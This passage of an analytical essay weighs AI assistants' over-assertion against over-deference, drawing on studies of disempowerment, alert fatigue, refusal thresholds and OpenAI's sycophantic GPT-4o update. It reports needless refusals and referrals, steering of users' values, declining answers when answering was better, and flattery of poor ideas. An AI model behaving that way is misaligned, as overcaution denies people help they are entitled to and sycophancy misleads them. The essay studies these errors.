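In trials, researchers arrange the advice that people receive. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that someone ends up with false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each of these outcomes as none, mild, moderate or severe.

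Directive guidance can fall under two of the headings. Telling a user that their partner is "toxic" and that the user must leave counts as potential distortion of value judgments. Writing a breakup message word for word, or telling the user to send it now, counts as potential distortion of action. Severity depends largely on how much the user hands over, ranging from mild for asking "should I send this now?" to severe for leaving decisions to the assistant across many parts of life. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the ratings, over 95% of which were within one level of a human's.

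Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds each appeared in more than 0.01%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on health, compared with under 1% on software. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that 0.018% of conversations had led users to act against their own values. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then come back to say that "it wasn't me". The real rate is probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to return and report it.

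In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were well below average where the transcript showed that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that was not theirs.

Most of this guidance was not over-assertion, because users had asked for it, often repeatedly. The study adds evidence that people follow an assistant's instructions in close relationships and sometimes regret it. When a user asks for a moral verdict, Sharma and colleagues class a direct answer as disempowering and prefer that the assistant decline, ask for consent or turn the user back to their own values. A drawback of this standard is that someone who wanted a frank opinion, and would have weighed it sensibly, could fairly call such a reply redirecting.

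The same tension appears in *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models support people's control over their own lives. It tested 25 models on six behaviors, with 500 simulated messages for each behavior. OpenAI's o3 graded every reply, starting from 10 points and deducting for listed faults.

| Behavior | Simulated user's message | Reply that scores well | Average score |
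|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asks for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | States a very unusual priority | Helps on those terms | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Contains one false statement | Points out the error | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | Leaves the decision to the user | 39.2% |
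| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Guides without revealing it | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Declines and explains its limits | 33.0% |

The Avoid Value Manipulation tests come closest to measuring over-assertion. In each one, a user who cares deeply about something unusual, such as palindromes, must choose between it and a conventional benefit, such as money. A model loses points for steering the user towards the conventional benefit. Anthropic's models did this most, averaging 25%, the lowest score of any developer, compared with 56% for Meta's and 52% for xAI's. But Anthropic's models scored highest on Defer Important Decisions, which tests whether a model leaves important decisions to the user, with 60% compared with 18% for xAI's.

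A high score can reflect over-assertion. Users in the Defer Important Decisions tests explicitly ask for a decision and explain why they want one, so a model that declines withholds what they asked for. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores, such as experienced users who would rather have a best guess than a clarifying question. They also warn developers against treating the scores as targets. The palindrome cases are deliberately odd to avoid triggering safety filters, and a real person with such a priority might welcome one sentence about the money. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, so the ranking of developers may have changed.

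### Ignoring the assistant or asking again

In many exchanges, over-assertion does little harm. A user can skip the warning, reword the request or open a different chatbot, whereas a user the assistant never warned has nothing to react to. The restaurant investor who gets the letter along with a needless sentence about emergency savings has lost almost nothing. Rewording often works too, since Kireyev found many pairs of nearly identical requests where the model refused one and answered the other.

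But users can only work around an intervention that they notice. A flat refusal is obvious, but a deliberately vague answer, or a letter in which the assistant has softened a commitment, may pass for the best it can do. Users also have to doubt the intervention, and familiarity with chatbots does not seem to make them more skeptical. In the British trial, people with more experience of chatbots were more likely to follow the advice, as were younger people. Rewording a request also takes some skill. A biologist can explain why a protocol is routine, but someone who has just received an unfamiliar diagnosis may not know how to phrase a question so that the assistant will answer it.

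Telling users to consult a professional fails most clearly when they have no professional to turn to. Suppose a tenant with an eviction hearing on Monday asks what to write on a court form, and the assistant says only to consult a lawyer. A tenant who has a lawyer loses the time it takes to call. One who can't afford a lawyer, or can't get an appointment before Monday, may hand in the form with the wrong box ticked. Both cases count equally in refusal rates and average satisfaction scores.

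Some users have few other people to ask. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on Claude involved someone whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. These users have fewer places to go when an assistant refuses to help, and fewer people to tell them when its confident objection is mistaken. They also have fewer people to tell them when the assistant is wrong to agree with them, so agreeing with them more is not the solution.

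Sharma and colleagues argue that in an acute crisis, a user's immediate safety should come before their independence. Someone who resents a referral to emergency help at the time may well be glad of it later. The tenant is in no such danger, so the assistant can explain the form, say which parts it is unsure of and mention free legal advice, and the tenant will still have something to hand in on Monday.

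## Weighing the two errors by expected cost

Going along with a poor plan can cost a user thousands of dollars, while a needless warning usually takes a few seconds to read. But most plans are not poor, and many warnings change nothing. A fair comparison multiplies each cost by the chance of incurring it. The restaurant investment can serve as an example, using illustrative chances and dollar amounts.

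### When a concern is worth stating

Let p be the chance that the plan is poor, and L the loss if a poor plan goes ahead. An assistant that writes the letter silently leaves the user with an expected loss of pL. If it writes the letter and states a concern, it has some chance q of averting a poor plan, so the expected loss falls to p(1 − q)L. The user also bears a cost c in time and irritation. Stating the concern is better when pL > p(1 − q)L + c, which simplifies to

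pqL > c

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a user's planned investment is poor, and a 20% chance that raising a concern would stop the user from making a poor one. With $20,000 at stake, raising the concern is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × $20,000 = $400 on average. If reading it costs the user the equivalent of $5, the assistant should raise it. If the user were investing only $20, raising the concern would be worth 40 cents, and the assistant should stay quiet. The break-even stake is $250.

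Five dollars is a high estimate if it covers only lost time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a hospital system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds each. At $60 an hour, that is 8 cents per alert. The rest of the $5 is for irritation, which is much harder to price.

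### Sound plans that a concern deters

The rule so far assumes that a concern never stops a good plan. Let s be the chance that it does, and G the value of the good plan that the user gives up. The assistant should then speak only when

pqL > c + (1 − p)sG

If a sound investment would be worth $5,000 to the user, silence is better once s passes about 8.8%. At that point, 50 stated concerns would prevent one $20,000 loss, but they would also deter about four sound plans worth $5,000 each and cause irritation valued at $250, so the gains and losses cancel out. Ignoring irritation, a concern in this example is worth stating only if it deters poor plans at least 2.25 times as often as sound ones.

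The British advice trial suggests that people often follow an assistant's advice, but unlike research on medical software, it doesn't separate good advice from bad. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients. Each case contained one dangerous prescription. Sometimes the software flagged it, sometimes the software missed it and flagged a safe drug instead, and sometimes there were no alerts.

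| Software | Missed the dangerous prescription | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented about 83% of the errors that students would otherwise have made, and false alerts stopped about 61% of the safe prescriptions they would otherwise have written. The first effect is only 1.35 times the second. With those values of q and s, a concern about the restaurant would prevent about $1,660 in losses but also about $2,760 in good investments. These figures shouldn't be applied directly to other settings, since the students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate and may have thought it safer to leave a drug out. But they show that for a concern to be worthwhile, the user must be able to tell good concerns from bad ones as well as be willing to act on them.

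Expertise only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A concern about the restaurant will probably be more useful if it points to something the user can check. A user who is told "The offer locks your money in for five years" can read the terms and reject the warning if it is mistaken, which they can't do if they are only told "This seems risky."

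Lyell and colleagues also found that students missed more dangerous prescriptions when the software failed to flag them than when they worked without the software, presumably because they took the lack of an alert as reassurance. A user who has come to expect warnings from an assistant may likewise take it as approval when the assistant writes a letter without one.

### Refusing, asking or doing nothing

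Suppose the assistant refuses to write the letter, and this stops half of the sound plans and half of the bad ones. At p = 0.1, the refusal prevents $1,000 in expected losses but forfeits $2,250 in expected gains. Refusing beats silence only if p is above 0.2. It beats stating a concern only if p is above about 0.29, assuming the stated concern deters no sound plans. The table gives the average benefit of each response compared with silence, excluding any irritation that a refusal causes.

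| Chance that the plan is poor | Concern that deters no sound plans | Concern that deters 5% of sound plans | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$75 | −$170 | −$2,250 |
| 10% | +$395 | +$170 | −$1,250 |
| 20% | +$795 | +$595 | $0 |
| 30% | +$1,195 | +$1,020 | +$1,250 |
| 50% | +$1,995 | +$1,870 | +$3,750 |

Refusal looks good in the bottom rows mainly because it stops more plans than a one-sentence warning does. But it will stop fewer than half of the users who can get the letter from another chatbot in a minute. The table also leaves out the user's right to make the decision, which may rule out refusal even where it comes out best in the table.

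The structure of this choice is more than 25 years old. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule a meeting. The program could open the calendar, ask whether the user wanted it, or do nothing. Let B be the gain from acting when the user wants the action, and C the loss from acting when they don't. Acting has a higher expected value than doing nothing when the chance that the user wants it exceeds a threshold:

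p* = C / (B + C)

For the refusal, B is half of $20,000 and C is half of $5,000, which gives the threshold of 0.2 found above.

An assistant can also ask before acting. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but a question before a welcome action is a small nuisance. The single threshold therefore becomes two. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one. Stating a concern is a similar middle option in the restaurant case. If concerns deter 5% of sound plans, the assistant should stay silent when p is below 6%, state a concern between 6% and about 27%, and consider refusing only above that.

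Horvitz expected both thresholds to change with circumstances. If a user is deep in another task, an unwanted interruption does more harm, so the program should be surer before acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold should be lower. Users could also set the thresholds themselves. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing, because Horvitz preferred a program that did less but did it correctly. Similarly, an assistant that can't judge the restaurant's prospects can still point out the five-year term.

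### Better judgment or a different threshold

Moving an assistant's threshold for objecting to a plan trades one error for the other. Signal detection theory describes this trade by treating a decision as a judgment about whether a signal is present. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains the theory and combines it with the expected value of each outcome. Here the signal is a poor plan. Objecting to a poor plan is a hit, failing to object to one is a miss (over-deference), and objecting to a sound plan is a false alarm (over-assertion).

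The theory measures two things separately. The criterion is how much evidence someone requires before they object. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well they tell the two kinds of plan apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. An assistant that objects to 84% of poor plans and 50% of sound ones has a d′ of 1, and so does a more reluctant assistant that objects to 50% of poor plans and 16% of sound ones. An assistant needs a d′ of 2 to object to 84% of poor plans and only 16% of sound ones, and changing its criterion does not raise its d′.

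Instructions seem mostly to move an assistant's criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sent 13 models safe and unsafe requests under system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. The choice of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in criterion that other factors did not explain, compared with 8% for sensitivity. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more, without reliably making them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

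The average shift was modest. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, within the range that Gupta and Tanwisuth report for different prompts, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing ones would raise correct refusals from about 74% to 82% and false refusals from about 4% to 7%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common unsafe requests are and how much harm each error does. The newest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, so their results are less certain.

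Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a similar separation when models decide whether an action is warranted. They asked 44 open models questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Larger models in the same family were generally better at telling the cases apart (sensitivity), but size did not determine how ready a model was to approve an action (criterion). Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one leaned toward approving actions and the other toward rejecting them. They could also shift a model's criterion by altering its internal activations, with no significant change in sensitivity. This made overly reluctant models more accurate and overly willing ones less accurate.

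A developer who makes an assistant blunter should therefore expect more needless objections along with more useful ones, unless its judgment also improves. These experiments used harmful requests and household tools. Judging a stranger's investment is much harder, and a lower d′ worsens the trade-off between the two errors.

### How needless warnings weaken useful ones

The estimates so far treat each concern separately, but needless warnings reduce q, because a user who has read many of them may skim the next one. If q fell from 0.2 to 0.02, raising a concern about the $20,000 investment would be worth $40 instead of $400, a loss of $360 in each such case. The break-even stake would rise from $250 to $2,500.

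Suppose that out of 100 letters, one involves $20,000 and the rest involve $20 each. An assistant that warns only about the large one produces an average net benefit of $395. If it warns about all 100 and q drops to 0.02, it produces an average net loss of about $456. Most of that loss comes from irritation, at $5 per warning, but the drop in q also removes most of the benefit of the warning about the $20,000 letter.

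*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) reports a version of this problem in an assistant that watches a user's screen and offers help. Its designers used Horvitz's method to decide when to interrupt, but the assistant still sometimes made too many suggestions. The method treats each action as independent, but the value of another suggestion depends on how many the user is already seeing, so the designers limited the assistant to one suggestion a minute.

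The best evidence on ignored warnings comes from medicine, where software alerts doctors to drug interactions and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.6 million alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care and almost none of the drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If users of an assistant reacted the same way, six or seven extra warnings per conversation would lower q from 0.2 to about 0.02.

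That calculation is rough because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not vary the number of reminders, so clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. Those who received more drug alerts were more likely to accept reminders. The study also found no sign that clinicians responded less to a new reminder as months went by. Repetition seems to have mattered more than how long a reminder had been in use, since acceptance fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

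However, attention can fade within a single session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. One of the requests was for a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result.

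Fatigue is only one reason clinicians ignore alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that they may also override an alert because it repeats an earlier one, doesn't fit the patient or conflicts with a justified decision. In a trial across 38 clinics, *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches* found that doctors overrode or dismissed 83% of alerts about headache care and acted on 11%. The alert did not improve patients' headaches. But researchers who checked the records of 1,355 patients found that 46% either had no confirmed headache disorder of the relevant kind or were already seeing a neurologist, so many of the dismissals were probably correct.

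Poorly chosen alerts can at least be removed with little loss. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 76% of doctors found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted to dismissing some without reading them. The researchers then removed two types of alert, which had produced about 13,000 alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. The removed alerts apparently had little effect, although the result does not show that doctors paid more attention to the rest.

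### Testing the case for an asymmetry

Some of these numbers are evidence that an assistant should lean towards objecting. The argument assumes that a missed objection can do more harm than a needless one, and that poor plans are common enough for that difference to matter. It also assumes that users can ignore an objection but may be unable to undo a bad decision, and that because one model advises millions of people, a tendency to agree repeats the same mistake on a huge scale. Each premise holds in some cases and fails or reverses in others.

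When an assistant can raise a concern in one sentence, the severity of the possible loss favors speaking. Losing $20,000 is 4,000 times as bad as the $5 cost of reading a warning. The true ratio may be higher because the money is the user's emergency savings, and in standard utility theory, as Lynn and colleagues explain, a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. But an objection that stops a sound plan deprives the user of whatever the plan was worth, which for a good job or a useful medical treatment can match the loss from a bad investment. Severity therefore supports voicing a brief concern much better than it supports refusal or forceful persuasion.

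A severe error can have a low expected cost if it is rare enough. If only one plan in 1,000 were poor, the concern about the restaurant would be worth $4, less than the cost of reading it. But users might mostly bring an assistant decisions they already doubt, so p could be higher in conversations than in life generally. The experiments on agreement and refusal do not measure p in real conversations, because researchers chose the disputes, puzzles and requests in advance.

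The argument from reversibility depends on which mistake the user can still correct, and by when. It is strongest when one mistake can be corrected quickly and the other can't. The investor can ignore a warning in seconds but can't get the money back for five years. The tenant with the Monday hearing is in the opposite position, because help that arrives on Tuesday is too late. Silence can also be reversible. If the restaurant letter only opens negotiations, the assistant can still raise the five-year term when the user sends the contract.

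Scale is the weakest of the four premises. An overly cautious model repeats its mistakes as widely as an overly agreeable one, so adding users multiplies both sides of pqL > c by the same factor and does not change which side is larger. For example, a needless five-second warning shown once to each of a billion users would take up about 1.4 million hours.

What a shared model can change is whether losses arrive together. Let σ² be the variance of one user's loss and ρ the correlation between any two users' losses. For N users, the variance of the average loss is

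σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If losses are independent, ρ is zero and the variance approaches zero as N grows. If one flaw leads a model to endorse the same bad investment everywhere, ρ is positive and the variance never falls below ρσ². The expected loss per person is the same either way, but many simultaneous failures could overwhelm a bank or a clinic that would cope with them one at a time. A model that steers everyone away from the same useful treatment would cause a similar problem. But a developer that finds a shared flaw can correct it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its overly agreeable update in April 2025.

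Together, the premises make a good case for stating a concern when the stakes are large, the decision is hard to reverse and the concern is specific enough for the user to check. They do not show that over-deference is the worse error in general. Over-assertion can easily be worse when the assistant refuses a request or when users follow its concerns without checking them.

### When the numbers are unreliable

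The rule requires an estimate of p, and an assistant may have a poor one. Stronger interventions need better estimates because acting on a poor one does more damage. Suppose the assistant believes that p is 0.1 when the true figure is 0.02. A concern that deters no sound plans is still worth stating, because its threshold is only 0.125%. But if the concern deters 5% of sound plans, the same mistake turns an expected gain of $170 into an expected loss of $170. An assistant that refuses because it believes p is 0.4 when it is 0.1 costs the user $1,250 on average.

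Even a model with a good estimate of its chance of being right may fail to use it. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told six models from 2024 how right and wrong answers to a multiple-choice question would be scored, and let them decline to answer. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, declining was always best, but the models declined only 6% to 42% of difficult science questions. In a gambling version with no question to answer, they declined 93% to 99% of the time. The models could weigh the odds, but not reliably when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence.

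Models sometimes answered when they should have declined and sometimes declined when they should have answered. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses eight, answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 89%. One model declined at 95% confidence on the grounds that the possible loss was too large, although answering would have gained 0.55 points on average. Giving models the three tasks as separate steps raised their average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31 under these rules. When the penalty for a wrong answer was small, the same method slightly lowered scores because models still declined questions on which they should have guessed.

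Newer studies disagree about how far this problem persists. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the penalty for mistakes rose, even when their stated confidence made declining the better choice. Telling them to use that confidence hardly helped. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, declined more often when it was less confident. It also responded to instructions about how confident it should be, although it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have. Dong and colleagues found that models' choices depended on whether an action would help or harm, but barely on how much. An assistant with this weakness might treat a $20 investment and a $20,000 one alike.

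None of these tests required models to judge a user's plan, which usually has no answer key. But the results suggest that, as a practical safeguard, the assistant should estimate the chance of a problem and the size of the loss separately before deciding whether to speak up.

Another objection is that the costs may have no common unit. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's approach to modern assistants by adding up the benefits to the task and to the user's long-term goals, then subtracting weighted costs for interruption, questions, mistakes and lost privacy. Somebody has to choose the weights, and different users would choose differently. The paper also treats permission as a requirement that no benefit can outweigh, so an assistant without authority to email the friend should not do so, however large the expected savings.

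Rough comparisons are sometimes enough. An assistant does not have to measure irritation exactly to know that one sentence about a five-year lock-in would bother most people less than losing $400. With a message ending a marriage, however, the assistant cannot settle whether the marriage is worth more than the freedom to leave it, and the same outcome may be a loss to one user and a relief to another. The assistant is then uncertain about the sign of L as well as its size, and a more precise estimate of p would not help.

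## Why user ratings and complaints count the two errors differently

A developer needs to know how often its assistant makes each error in order to weigh the two. Its most plentiful evidence comes from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, return visits and public complaints. But this evidence may undercount over-deference, because users notice an unwanted lecture as they read it but may never find out that they needed a warning they didn't get.

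### Errors that users can and cannot see

Suppose an assistant makes 50 errors of each kind in a day, and users notice 80% of the needless objections but only 10% of the missing ones. If everyone who notices an error clicks thumbs-down, the developer counts 40 cases of over-assertion and 5 of over-deference, although the two are equally common. More generally, let D and A be the true numbers of over-deference and over-assertion errors, and let v_D and v_A be the shares that users notice and report. Then

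reported ratio = (D / A) × (v_D / v_A)

The developer sees only the reported ratio. To recover D / A from it, the developer would need to know v_D, which it could learn only by finding the missing objections some other way.

An answer that lacks a needed objection can even count as a success. In the example, 45 users got a pleasant answer and the help they asked for, and some will click thumbs-up. The restaurant investor would probably rate the acceptance letter highly on the day and discover the five-year term only when they needed the money. Earlier evidence fits this pattern. Most of the students Bo and colleagues studied did not notice that one of their chatbots was more agreeable. In the ratings Sharma and colleagues analyzed, users liked conversations in which they handed decisions to Claude, except where the transcript showed that they later regretted it.

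However, some over-assertion is just as hard to notice, because a user who believes a mistaken objection may even be grateful for it. Over-deference is also sometimes obvious, as when an assistant lavishly praises a silly idea. If reporting depends on visibility, users should report lectures, refusals and crude flattery fairly reliably, and mostly miss silent compliance and mistaken objections that they believed.

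### Lower ratings for a franker assistant

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, that differed only in their system prompts. The baseline version had no added instructions. The objective version had to put accuracy before agreement and hold its position unless the user gave it a reason to change. The soft-sycophantic version agreed first and raised concerns gently, while the hard-sycophantic version agreed even when that contradicted its own knowledge and backed down whenever the user objected.

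The benchmark results show that the instructions worked. The first two columns of the table use different sets of questions, so their results aren't comparable. In the pressure test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The last column covers cases where the model received each side's account of the same quarrel in turn and found neither narrator at fault.

| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure | Cleared both sides of a quarrel |
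|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three questions with one of the versions: whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day working week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. The discussions averaged about 3.4 exchanges. On 5-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than either sycophantic version.

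The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline. With about 50 people per version, the study could have been too small to detect a slight gain. The baseline was also already very agreeable, which may have left little approval to gain. On three sets of opinion questions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. It was also at least as likely as the sycophantic versions to judge a piece of work more favorably once the user claimed to like it.

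The accuracy figures come from benchmarks, and the discussion topics had no correct answers, so the ratings don't show that people prefer inaccurate answers. The objective version also differed from the others in more than its willingness to disagree, because it was instructed to skip unnecessary praise, be brief, and point out flawed assumptions even when nobody had asked. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not separate tone from disagreement, so the lower ratings could reflect a brusque manner, the disagreement itself, or both. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* found that models can engage more with a user's view while keeping their own judgment, so a warmer version of the objective assistant might have lost much less approval.

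Some of the low ratings may also have been fair, because an assistant that points out every gap in a user's reasoning is sometimes over-asserting. Someone chatting about plastic bags, for example, may not want to hear about each one.

The study provides little evidence that the franker, objective version left people better off. Participants changed their stated opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, although the evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline. Becoming less confident may benefit people on questions where they are too sure of themselves, but the study had no way of identifying those people.

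In a second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one about a wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.34 points with the objective version and 0.29 with the baseline. Adjusted for first-draft quality, the final scores differed by 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.15. Email quality alone would therefore have given a developer no reason to choose the less popular assistant.

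### Whether training on preferences is to blame

Training on people's preferences is also the usual explanation for why assistants flatter. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training.

Before models learn from preferences, they usually go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers and nobody compares one answer with another. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy before and after each stage in three ways: how often the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, how often it echoed a user's opinion, and how far it validated people who asked for advice. This gave nine comparisons, one for each combination of model and measure.

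After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. It made Tülu 3 echo opinions 7.2 points more often but abandon correct answers 5.8 points less often. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning came from training on tasks with checkable answers, which has no obvious connection to what users like. After that training, OLMo 3 echoed opinions 11.7 points more often.

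The training data support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that made the models more agreeable when strengthened, then measured how strongly different training examples triggered it. Supervised fine-tuning examples triggered it about as strongly as preference data in two of the three models and slightly less strongly in OLMo 3, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

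These results do not rule out preferences as a partial cause. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers triggered the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, so the choices did lean towards agreement. Larger commercial models that had learned from preferences also wrote a sizable share of the example answers, and the small models may have picked up the habit by imitating them. The results may not hold for much larger models, and they provide little evidence about training on clicks from a live product, which OpenAI tried in April 2025.

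### An update that passed its tests

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. For an update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, reward training restrained or increased sycophancy depending on how much weight each signal carried.

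OpenAI then A/B tested the new version, giving it to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The formal evaluations also looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had reacted well, and completed the release on Friday, April 25.

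Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback.

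The same update had pleased one group of users and annoyed another within days. Perhaps people welcome a compliment the first time and find it grating by the twentieth. They may also enjoy praise for their own ideas but find it absurd when it goes to a stranger's. OpenAI has not published data that could distinguish between these explanations. But the cafe user was not going to open the cafe. They could see the error because they already knew the right answer, while people who need an objection usually don't know it.

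The version that OpenAI restored dated from March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic. OpenAI still made it the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The first warning that something was wrong had also come in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were not complaints, so some of the people most affected by an agreeable assistant may have been among its most enthusiastic users.

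Return visits have the same weakness as ratings. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because they show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But in a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study shows that frequent return visits are weak evidence that users are doing well, though it does not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more.

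### A less agreeable model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to challenge delusional beliefs. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from PCWPlus, reports that in OpenAI's targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early real-world use, OpenAI measured a drop of 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

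Many users disliked GPT-5. They called it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash* (2025) reports that Altman conceded OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people valued parts of GPT-4o, even if GPT-5 performed better in most ways. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year.

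These complaints were only partly about over-assertion, since a model can have a cooler tone without objecting to anything the user says. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to the new model and had preferred GPT-4o's style. Other complaints are closer to over-assertion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that users attributed some of the difference in GPT-5.2, a later model, to safeguards that looked for health concerns and discouraged close relationships with the chatbot. A user might call the model cold because it suggested seeking help when they wanted to vent, or because it didn't agree with their false belief.

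It was also hard to tell from the protests how many people were unhappy. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. During a podcast with Altman, the host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the live chat. A very small share of ChatGPT's users was enough to produce a lot of protest. But the 0.1% figure probably understates the demand for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, so most people couldn't choose it.

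### Complaints about preaching and pushback

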